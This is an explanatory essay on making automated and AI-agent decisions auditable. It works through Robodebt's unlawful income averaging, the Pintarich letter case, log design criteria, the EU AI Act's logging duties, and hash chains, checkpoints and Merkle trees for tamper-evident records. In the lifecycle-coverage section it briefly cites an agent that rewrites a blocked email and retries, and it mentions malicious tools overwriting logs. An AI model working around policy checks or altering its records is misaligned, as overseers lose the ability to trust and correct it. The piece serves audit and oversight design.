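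Australian social security payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients have to report. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims, describes how the scheme worked. The system took a person's income over a longer period from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with her reports. If this suggested an overpayment, she received a letter asking her to confirm or update her income. If she didn't send enough evidence, the system assumed she had earned the averaged amount in every fortnight and demanded repayment.

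The government could then add a penalty, take her tax refund or collect money from her bank account. Murphy notes that people often had great difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Someone who had received the correct benefit but lost her payslips could therefore end up with a debt.

Take a person who earns 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of the year, at 2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the other 13. She reports this accurately and receives a benefit only when she has no work. Suppose, to keep the scale simple, that the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. For a fortnightly income y, her entitlement is:

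b(y) = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, y − 200))

In a fortnight with no income, she is entitled to 500 dollars, which is what she received. Averaging divides 26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, which would entitle her to only 100. The system therefore finds an overpayment of 400 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or 5,200 dollars in all, although she owes nothing.

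Suppose a second person really earns 1,000 dollars every fortnight but hides it in 13 of them and claims the full benefit for those. The system again arrives at 5,200 dollars, and this time it is right. Both people have the same yearly total, so recalculating from it cannot distinguish the honest claimant from the dishonest one. To tell them apart, an official needs to know what each of them earned in each fortnight.

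### Why the method had no lawful basis

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment is a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one. The provision the government relied on applies only if the person was not entitled to the payment. Since entitlement depended on fortnightly income, a yearly total could not establish a debt without some evidence that the income was steady.

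Brumby-Rendell (2019), in *Written Submissions of the Applicant*, made further arguments on behalf of Deanna Amato, a former student whose debt became the test case. The Act lets officials spread income over longer periods in certain situations, none of which applied to her, which suggests they may not do so otherwise. It also lets them obtain actual pay figures, so they had no need to guess. By treating silence as confirmation, the scheme made people prove they had been entitled to their benefits, although the Act put the burden on the government. These are one side's arguments, but the government conceded the central point before the hearing.

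Amato had worked for a café and received Austudy, a benefit for students, for part of 2012. Officials assessed her debt three times.

| Date | Basis | Debt before penalty | Was the rule applied correctly? | Was the rule valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2018 | Averaged tax data | $2,924.28 | No, it included a fortnight without Austudy | No |
| 6 March 2019 | Averaged tax data | $2,504.42 | Yes | No |
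| 21 August 2019 | Information from her employer and bank | $0 | Yes | Yes |

The first debt figure was higher than the $2,882.20 of Austudy she had received for the period. The letters went to an old address, and she learned of the debt only in January 2019, after the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87. When she contacted the department, officials did what they called a "quality compliance check". They found that the start date was wrong and lowered the debt, but left the averaging in place. The department asked her employer for the actual figures only after she sued.

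The check corrected how the rule was applied but did not test the rule itself. Recomputing the debt, or proving cryptographically that the software had followed its formula, would have confirmed the second demand. An auditor could have recomputed a hundred such debts and found no errors, even though all the decisions were invalid. Someone had to compare the formula with the Act to find the fault.

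Tribunals did make that comparison. According to Murphy, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews individual government decisions, had rejected averaging about 29 times by 30 May 2017. The government kept the formula and did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone.

On 27 November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that the demand on Amato was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the debt. The Canberra Times reported that the government also conceded it had unlawfully added a 10 per cent penalty and taken her tax refund. Pro Bono Australia reported that, a week before the order, an internal email had told staff to stop raising debts based on averaged earnings alone.

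The government conceded, so no judge ruled on a contested argument, and the orders covered only Amato. In 2021, again by agreement, Murphy made a declaration for everyone in the class action. It covers decisions where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government, relying solely on averaged tax data, assumed that a person had earned more than she reported. Such a decision was invalid unless the government had evidence that the person's income was probably steady, or other evidence for its assumption. The same division by 26 could therefore support a lawful debt if, for example, an employment contract showed a fixed salary.

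A person may still owe money even if the decision demanding it was invalid. Some recipients had been overpaid, and officials later recalculated their debts from payslips. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful demand tainted the new calculation too, but Murphy thought this argument weak. A reviewer would have to judge the two decisions separately, because the averaged demand was invalid when the government made it, while the later debt was based on proper evidence.

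### What officials knew

The debts were easy to recompute, but it took years to find out what officials knew about the law. In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior public servants actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He cited the old advice to prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which Catherine Holmes led from August 2022, uncovered much more evidence. The Commonwealth gave it over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Commission's preface. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, adds that the class action's lawyers had never seen many of the documents that became public.

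According to the Commission's account, which Beach quotes, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the Act used actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, the ministers Marise Payne and Scott Morrison were told in a briefing that the department considered a change in the law necessary. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet in which they stated that no legislation was required. They did not mention averaging, and they falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the department's legal position had apparently reversed.

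The Commission also concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, by which time it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Outside scrutiny did not stop it, and the Commission found that one Ombudsman's report had been obtained through deception involving the Department of Social Services.

None of this knowledge affects the five tests. A debt that rested only on averaging in August 2015 was invalid even if the official who raised it had never heard of the legal advice. Knowledge matters when a court decides who is responsible. After the Commission, the victims' lawyers added a claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires an official to have acted beyond their powers, to have known the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and to have intended, foreseen or recklessly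 disregarded the harm it caused. The lawyers could establish the first requirement from the calculations alone, but they needed the memos for the other two.

### Refunds and settlements

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2020, it began cancelling the debts and returning the money. It had refunded $707.9 million by the time of the first settlement, so the further $112 million that Murphy approved in 2021 mostly compensated people for being without their money.

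Two victims applied in September 2024 to appeal against the first settlement because of the new documents, and the parties reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025. On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the earlier orders and approved a settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, on top of the 112 million. The new settlement includes 475 million for compensation, of which 35 million is a commission for the firm that funded the appeal, and up to 60 million for administration.

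People who made repayments on wholly averaged debts can take a fixed 1,750 dollars or ask for an individual assessment. A new category covers people with a recognised psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. The last payments should go out by the end of July 2028.

Because the parties settled, no court has found that the five senior officials named in the claim committed misfeasance. Beach did consider the case against them stronger for the years from 2017 onwards.

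Records of the calculations did help with redress. To work out who was entitled to what, the government had to sort about 648,000 class members by how it had calculated their debts, and the accounting firm KPMG had to verify the sorting for the first settlement. Without those records, the debts would still have been invalid, but many victims would have had trouble showing that their own debts were among the invalid ones.

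### When a letter is not a decision

A dispute over a tax bill raised the question of whether a computer-generated letter was a decision at all, whereas in Robodebt nobody doubted that the government had decided to demand the money. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office 1,156,787.72 dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. In December 2014, an officer typed some details into a template. The resulting letter, which went out before the officer had read it, stated that the office agreed to accept a payout figure of 839,115.43 dollars, including estimated interest.

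Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power to waive and could not take the waiver back.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but they disagreed about its legal effect. Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the office had made no decision on it, and Pintarich lost.

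Kerr dissented. He observed that software already makes decisions without human thought, and said the legal idea of a decision has to take this into account. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown its letter by pointing to thoughts the recipient could not have known. He also worried about the bank, which had lent money relying on the letter. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stands.

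Kerr's test suits automated decisions better, because a reviewer can apply it to what the agency did and sent. Under the majority's test, the reviewer has to find out what someone was thinking. Typing the same details into the template would presumably reproduce the letter, but that would not show whether the officer had decided to waive anything. The judges had to rely on his testimony and on a note from three days before the letter, which recorded that the tax should be paid while the office considered the interest. If software acts with no human involvement, there might be no decision to challenge under the majority's test.

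Parliament can avoid that result by statute. The Business Names Registration Act 2011 already treats a program's decision as the agency's own, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2026 guidance recommends similar provisions for new automated schemes. Such provisions might not have helped Pintarich, however, because they cover systems that Parliament has authorised to make decisions, and his letter came from a template that the tax office used for correspondence.

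### Is legitimacy then only legality?

Legitimacy at commit requires more than legality, because an organisation's internal policy and the limits of what it has delegated also bind whoever acts for it, including its software. The retailer's payment at 10:05 broke no statute but was still illegitimate because it broke the retailer's own rules. For public bodies, legitimacy and legality are closer, and Robodebt was illegitimate because it broke the Social Security Act.

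Internal limits do not all have the same force, however. The tax officer in Pintarich's case thought that a more senior colleague had to approve any waiver above $75,000, but the parties accepted that he had legal authority to waive all the interest. If he had knowingly waived it all, the waiver would probably have bound the tax office, even if his managers had disciplined him for it. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether an internal limit is part of the grant of authority or only an instruction to the person who holds that authority.

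The objection is stronger when the law itself is unjust. The department had advised in early 2015 that averaging needed new legislation. If Parliament had passed that legislation, the demand for 5,200 dollars could have met all five tests, and a woman who had reported her income honestly would still have had to pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, argued in The Conversation that averaging contradicted decades of social security policy and wrongly assumed that many recipients had stable earnings. Those would have been good reasons to vote against the law, but a debt raised under it would still have been authorised.

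Widespread compliance would not have made such a law just, either. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people question an institution less as it becomes part of daily life, and that automated systems gain an undeserved appearance of objectivity. The woman's remedy would have been political, but the government would have had to defend averaging openly in Parliament to pass the law. The Cabinet proposal avoided that debate by leaving averaging out.

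## What must a record contain for the question to be answerable?

Suppose the retailer's log records only that the agent asked to pay the 4,000-euro refund at 10:05 and that the software permitted it. The auditor cannot tell from this whether the payment was authorized, because the log would be the same if the manager had never withdrawn her approval.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes a criterion for whether a record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether an event in a given legal category stood in a given relation to another event. A record answers such a question if some procedure, applied to the record alone, gives the correct answer in every case the question covers. Janssen claims that this is possible only if the record contains both a typing, which places the events in the categories that the law or rule uses, and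 the relation on which the answer depends, for example that one piece of information came from another or that a permission was valid at a certain time. The criterion does not apply to questions about whether a system is fair, robust or explainable, because they do not concern particular events.

He works through four questions, comparing each with a bare log that contains only actions, times and whether the software permitted them.

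| Question | What the bare log contains | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | A system sent something | The category of the data and the type of channel |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action ran | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Each read and each message | Any link between what one agent read and what another sent, and which side of the barrier each was on |
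| Was delegated authority valid when an agent used it? | The agent used it | The grant, its scope, any withdrawal, and its state at the moment of use |

The auditor has to answer the question about delegated authority, which combines the authority test with the match test. The word "permitted" in the log shows only that the software let the payment through, which a faulty check would also have done. The auditor needs the approval with its time and scope, the withdrawal at 10:04, and a link between the payment and this particular approval. A log with the approval but not the withdrawal could be worse than no log, because a genuine approval for exactly 4,000 euros would make the payment look authorised.

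Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that ordinary logs typically contain an event such as "payment executed" but not the approvals and delegations behind it. They propose treating authorization as a state that changes over time and recording each change.

### Two permitted actions and a possible breach

In Janssen's information-barrier case, two agents work in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read deal-room documents, which contain unpublished information that could affect share prices. Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A reads the documents and B sends a message, and checking either action alone reveals nothing wrong. There is a breach only if information from A's documents reached B's message.

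The organisation's definition of the barrier determines what the record must contain. Under a strict definition, which computer scientists call noninterference, the contents of the deal room must make no difference to what the trading desk receives. The log of one run cannot establish this, because the claim is partly about what B would have sent if the documents had been different. A more practical approach is to label everything A reads and keep the label on it whenever an agent copies or reworks it. If a labelled message then reaches the trading desk, the log of that one run is enough to find the breach.

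But labels can get lost. Janssen mentions summaries that destroy the link to their source, tools whose workings nobody can observe, and people who read one screen and type into another. So a link in the record is good evidence that information flowed, but a missing link is weaker evidence that it didn't.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Janssen claims only that typing and relation are necessary. A record that has both can still be incomplete or dishonest, or put events in the wrong category. Robodebt's records classed certain amounts as debts and linked them to the tax data they came from, but those amounts were not debts under the Social Security Act. Whoever designs the log makes a legal judgement when choosing its categories. The record should therefore also keep the underlying facts, such as "yearly income divided by 26", so a reviewer can reclassify them.

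The criterion is also close to true by definition. Janssen describes a log that lacks the relevant information, then shows that the question cannot be answered from it. He concedes that the point would be trivial if real logs already had what he asks for. He is not entirely consistent about needing both elements, since his plan for testing the criterion includes a question that depends on typing alone. The criterion's practical value is as a checklist for log designers who might otherwise add more of the same events.

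Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit. One panel would see only the log, the second would also see the links between events, and the third would see the log, the links and legal categories. For each question, panellists could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the panel with only the log did as well on relational questions as the panel with all three, Janssen would accept that his criterion is false or trivial. His July 2026 version reports no results, and he had not yet recruited the panels. It would be useful to know how many panellists with only the log still answer yes or no, because a reviewer can easily mistake a suspicion for a finding.

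### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should deliver, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν whether the action complied with the policy, r who was responsible, and σ what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the system.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the refund's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
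| Action recoverability | What happened? | It includes the payment but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that a check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It omits the withdrawal of the approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent but not the person it acted for |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Staff can edit it without leaving a trace |

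The team measures action recoverability in two ways, because a log can list every action and still omit details that an auditor needs. Suppose a log lists all ten of a day's refunds but has only two of the five necessary fields for each. Its coverage, the share of actions listed, is 100%, but its fidelity, the share of necessary fields preserved, is 40%.

Lifecycle coverage matters because a final action can look legitimate out of context. In one of the team's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the new version. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor could not ask whether the agent had been working around the policy. But a gap in the log may also mean that nothing happened. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to record entry into every state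 that someone may later need to know about. A request awaiting approval would then leave a trace even if the approval never came.

Nian and colleagues also prove a small proposition about missing fields. Let F(π) be the fields needed to decide whether an action complied with policy π, and let R(L) be the relevant fields that an auditor can recover from record L. Then:

If F(π) contains a field that is not in R(L), then π(L) = ⊥

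The symbol ⊥ means undecidable. The proof follows directly from the team's definition of a decidable policy as one for which the record supplies every required field. A retailer that never logs withdrawals of approval therefore cannot show that any of its refunds had an approval still in force, however many payments it has logged.

The proposition is too strong if read literally, because one failed test is enough to fault an action. A refund of 6,000 euros breaks the 5,000-euro limit whatever the approval log contains. Janssen's criterion must be qualified in a similar way, since a bare log can be enough to decide one case even if it isn't enough to decide every case of its kind.

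### Evidence from agent software

Nian and colleagues draw on three studies to argue that agents need better records and can have them. All three studies use the team's own tools, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

To assess current software, the team uses a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security problems and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. The team reasons that a project with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the scan did not measure the records themselves. The count may also be too high. When the team scanned the agent OpenClaw with a later version of Agent Audit, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw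 deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.

Aegis, another of the team's tools, intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed record of the arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is not a good reason to leave tool calls unrecorded. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the team had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it reliably identifies only the agent that made the call, and it captures only part of the chain of people and agents who asked for it.

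The remaining study covers cases where the logs are already gone. In implicit execution tracing, the text that each agent writes carries a faint statistical signal tied to a secret key. An auditor with the keys scores the signal in a window that moves along the text and looks for points where the signal changes, which suggest that another agent has taken over. In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent.

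With all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. Someone who picked one of four agents at random would be right 25% of the time. The alternatives' low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than this comparison implies, but an auditor could hardly assign blame on such a result. The method also recovers only authorship. It might reveal which agent wrote the refund request, but it couldn't reveal the manager's withdrawal, which left no trace in that text.

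### A record for the refund

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a common format for recording individual decisions, the Decision Event Schema. Its groups of fields cover the inputs, the logic, the other systems involved, the quality of the decision, any human override, and the time. The model record below borrows from this schema and adds what the auditor needs to know about the grant and the origin of the rule.

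| Field | Entry for the refund | Test it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | One reference for the approval, the warehouse booking and the payment | All five, by linking the evidence |
| Actor and principal | The refund agent, acting for the retailer | Authority |
| Grant | The manager's approval at 10:00, her power to give it, its scope and its expiry | Authority and match |
| Grant status at commit | The manager withdrew the approval at 10:04 | Authority |
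| Policy version | The refund rule with the 5,000-euro limit | Valid rule in force |
| Basis of the policy | Who adopted the rule, under what power and on what advice | Valid rule in force |
| Facts and sources | The warehouse booking, in its version at 10:05 | Required facts |
| Completed steps | The second employee's check at 10:02 and how long it took | Required procedure |
| Act | The amount and account in the payment service's own entry | Match |
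| Commit time | 10:05, with the source of the clock and its possible error | All five |
| Human override | None; otherwise the original output, the person and the reason | Authority and procedure |
| Software versions | The model, prompts and settings | None, unless the rule prescribes them |
| Seal | A signature and a link to the previous record | None directly; it protects the other fields |

Solozobov requires only ten fields: the schema version, an identifier, the type of decision, the type of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a cryptographic link to the previous record, and the level of evidence. The auditor could have all ten for the refund and still be unable to apply any of the five tests. Even the full schema has no dedicated field for a revocable permission, although the retailer could enter the approval as an input.

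The level of evidence can be lightweight, sampled or full, depending on the risk and on how many decisions the system makes. Varying the level saves storage, but the system has to choose it when it makes the decision, and someone may later dispute a payment that seemed routine. Solozobov requires a new, linked record for information that arrives later. If the warehouse finds bricks in the box the next day, the retailer records that in a new entry linked to the 10:05 record, which stays unchanged.

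*Authorization Decision Log*, a draft standard for Dutch public bodies by Hofman, van der Meer and Trimpe, defines four levels of detail for recording decisions to allow or refuse a request to a computer system. In its example, a manager, Alice, tries to approve a colleague's holiday, and the software refuses because she has no signing authority. Level 1 contains the request and the refusal. Level 2 adds the exact version of the rules, and level 3 adds the information the software used, here the personnel system's response that Alice cannot sign. Level 4 adds the software's configuration. A reviewer needs level 3 to check whether the refusal was right, but the draft requires only the level 1 fields.

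For systems whose clocks disagree, the draft also suggests applying the policies that were in force a few seconds or minutes earlier. It acknowledges that policy changes then take longer to take effect. A retailer that treated approvals the same way could miss that an approval had been withdrawn one minute before a payment.

Refusals can easily go unrecorded if a system logs only the actions it takes. When software refuses a benefit claim, it makes no payment, so a log of payments contains nothing about the claim. B therefore recommends that systems record the decision itself and sign refusals the same way as approvals.

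B also points out that two matching records do not show which event came first. The approval service and the payment service may agree on the amount and the account, but somebody could have written the approval at 10:20 and backdated it. To establish the order, the approval service can create an unpredictable code when the manager approves. If the payment service cannot pay without the code and copies it into its own record, the payment must have come after the approval, whatever the clocks showed. B requires the code to work only once and to expire, since otherwise one approval could cover many payments or a very late one. The code proves only that the payment followed the approval. The payment at 10:05 would also carry a genuine code, unless the withdrawal had cancelled it.

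Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight, and the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's. The user gets a business-class ticket he cannot cancel. To find out which agent went wrong, he needs records from all three companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own part and pass along a shared identifier. Their proposal and B's are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and neither has any formal standing there.

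### Records from before the first decision

A Robodebt demand could score well on all five of Nian and colleagues' dimensions, which take the policy as given. The lawyers' early doubts about the formula were in the files from the scheme's design, not in the records of individual debts.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh extend record-keeping to this earlier period. They draw on English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether the process behind a decision was lawful rather than whether the outcome was right. They call an automated decision reviewable if the organisation has kept suitable records of the whole process, including what people did.

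| Stage | Steps that need records |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

The commissioning records could include board minutes, consultants' reports, the legal basis, impact assessments and contracts. They can show things that no log of individual decisions can, such as who adopted the rule and whether that person had the power to do so. Contracts matter because a supplier may hold the evidence. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how software had calculated a rental subsidy, because a third party owned the system and protected it as intellectual property.

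This approach can also reduce the need to explain the model. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a reviewer can check whether a decision was based on all the relevant factors and no others by looking at which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on and what data went into the decision, without knowing how the model combined them.

The framework does not prescribe fields, so an organisation could follow it and still fail to log the withdrawal of an approval. The Decision Event Schema does prescribe fields, but its policy version only identifies a rule and does not establish that anyone had the power to make it. An organisation can combine the two by linking each policy version to the file on that rule's adoption. This would help only if the file were accurate and complete, and Robodebt's Cabinet proposal, which was also a commissioning record, did not mention income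 averaging.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the organisations that use the system to monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the organisations that use the systems.

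These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The articles leave many details unspecified. Solozobov reads them as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but the wording he quotes does not mention tampering. Janssen finds nothing in the wording of Article 12 that requires legal categories or links between events, so a bare log might satisfy part of the duty. He relies more on Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and intervene. If the logs cannot show whether anyone was able to intervene, the organisation cannot use them as evidence that oversight was possible. He does not claim that Article 14 prescribes a format.

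Six months may also be too short for a dispute about an individual decision. Deanna Amato, for example, learned only in 2019 of a debt for 2012. The requirement to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose may justify keeping them longer for benefit decisions, but the Act leaves the provider and the user to decide how long.

### Privacy and retention

A record that lets a reviewer check every required fact may also be a second copy of someone's file. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold and gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not develop a way to resolve it.

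An organisation can record less data by logging a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Solozobov recommends this for personal inputs. A reviewer who has the original data can confirm that the system used the same data, but if the original is gone, the reviewer cannot read its contents from the hash. Hashes also protect some data poorly. Anyone with the hash of a fortnightly income could compute the hash of every plausible amount and look for a match, unless the organisation had added a secret value before hashing.

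Hofman and colleagues prefer logs that refer to data instead of copying it. The log records which version of the personnel system supplied an answer, and the reviewer retrieves the answer from there. This works only while the personnel system keeps its old versions. If the log lasts seven years and the personnel system deletes its history after two, the reviewer can no longer check the facts of a three-year-old decision. In their draft, they let organisations omit data for privacy reasons, but they recommend marking the omission and warn that full accountability is no longer possible if the software relied on the omitted data.

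Organisations can keep records smaller by including only what the rule makes relevant. To judge the refund, the auditor needs the warehouse booking, but not the customer's earlier purchases or her correspondence with the shop. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything risks surveillance and can make the important evidence hard to find. Their test is whether information is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review it.

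Employees have an interest in this too. A system that records how long the second employee keeps each file open, as evidence that she really checks it, also measures how fast she works.

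## How can a reviewer know that the record is true and complete?

Suppose the refund log now has every field the auditor needs, and it shows the manager confirming her approval at 10:04 instead of withdrawing it. Judging by the log, the payment at 10:05 was legitimate. But the retailer keeps the log, and someone there may have edited it last week. A record has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were made, and it is complete if it contains every event of the relevant kind from the period it covers. Cryptography can do a lot to protect integrity but much less to ensure completeness, which usually requires a second record kept by someone else.

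Most agent software protects its records poorly. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had cryptographic protection or any other way to reveal tampering.

### A log with four entries

The hashes that can stand in for personal data in a log can also protect the log itself. A hash has a fixed length, however long the data. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash:

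hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings. The table shows the refund log with invented four-character hashes. Real hashes are often 64 characters long.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00, manager approves 4,000 euros | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:04, manager withdraws the approval | b940 | 52da |
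| 3 | 10:05, payment of 4,000 euros goes out | 0f83 | e617 |
| 4 | 10:30, retailer lowers the limit to 3,000 euros | d25a | 38c9 |

An employee changes "withdraws" to "confirms" in entry 2. If he leaves the stored hashes alone, the auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2, gets 52da and finds b940 in the file. If he also replaces b940 with 52da, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its stored hash depends on b940. To hide the edit, he has to replace the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The new chain then has no faults. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out that a chain alone reveals only local edits, because someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain.

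A digital signature makes it harder for some people to rewrite the log. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from a hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. An employee without the private key can't sign a rewritten log, but the retailer has the key and can sign the new chain. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their scale of integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones, because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. The third party can confirm the signer's identity this way, but can't tell whether the signer has replaced the log.

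### A checkpoint that someone else holds

Suppose the retailer had sent the last hash, d25a, to its auditor at 11:00. The auditor could then use it to detect later changes to any entry logged up to that time. After the edit, the chain ends in 38c9, and the employee has no practical way to make a chain with the altered entry end in d25a. A hash that another party holds for this purpose is called a checkpoint. Without one, the auditor has to trust the operator even if the log is append-only, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes about logs that operators keep on their own systems.

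The checkpoint does not expose edits made before the auditor received it. If the employee had changed entry 2 at 10:45, the auditor would have received 38c9 at 11:00 and every later check would have matched. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a log of AI agents' tool calls with regular outside checkpoints and concedes that an operator could suppress entries before each one. More frequent checkpoints would leave less time for such changes, and a second signatory could also help.

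The retailer could also send the hash to a time-stamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a protocol in which the authority adds the time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns them. The authority never sees the log, and its stamp does not identify who asked for it. The stamp is good evidence that the log existed by that time, but not that the log is true, because the authority would also stamp the hash of a false log.

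An auditor may want to check one entry without receiving thousands of other customers' refunds. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes this possible. For the four entries, the retailer computes the hashes L₁ to L₄ and then combines them:

L₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), L₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄), root = H(L₁₂ ‖ L₃₄)

The auditor holds the root as her checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the retailer gives her the entry, L₁ and L₃₄. She computes L₂ from the entry, then L₁₂, then the root, and compares the result with the root she holds. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed a tree of this kind for logs that keep growing. To prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

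Crosby and Wallach's design assumes that the party keeping the log may be dishonest. That party could roll the log back to 10:03, continue it without the withdrawal, and show the new version to one auditor and the old version to another. Each version would look faultless to the auditor who saw it. They therefore add a second kind of proof, which shows that a later root covers the same past events as an earlier one. Auditors also have to collect roots from different sources and demand these proofs.

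Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, faces the same risk. Its designers wanted users to exchange roots, but according to *NovaFabric* (2026) they left the method for later work. *NovaFabric* instead has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. These methods still depend on somebody checking, because, as Crosby and Wallach warn, an operator who knows that nobody will audit a new entry can tamper with it undetected.

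### Events that nobody wrote down

If the approval service had never logged the withdrawal, the retailer would have a log of three unaltered entries, all correctly chained, signed and timestamped. Crosby and Wallach's guarantee covers an event only after someone has correctly added it to the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs of agents' actions, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

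In fact, no protection of the entries can supply what is missing, as Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves for claims such as "every email the agent sent had a valid grant". The proof is about rules for judging such claims. A sound rule answers "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false, but it may also answer "undecidable". Applied to refunds, the argument runs as follows:

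1. In one possible world, the agent makes payments a and b, both with valid grants, and logs both.
2. In another possible world, the agent also makes payment c, which has no grant, and leaves it out of the log.
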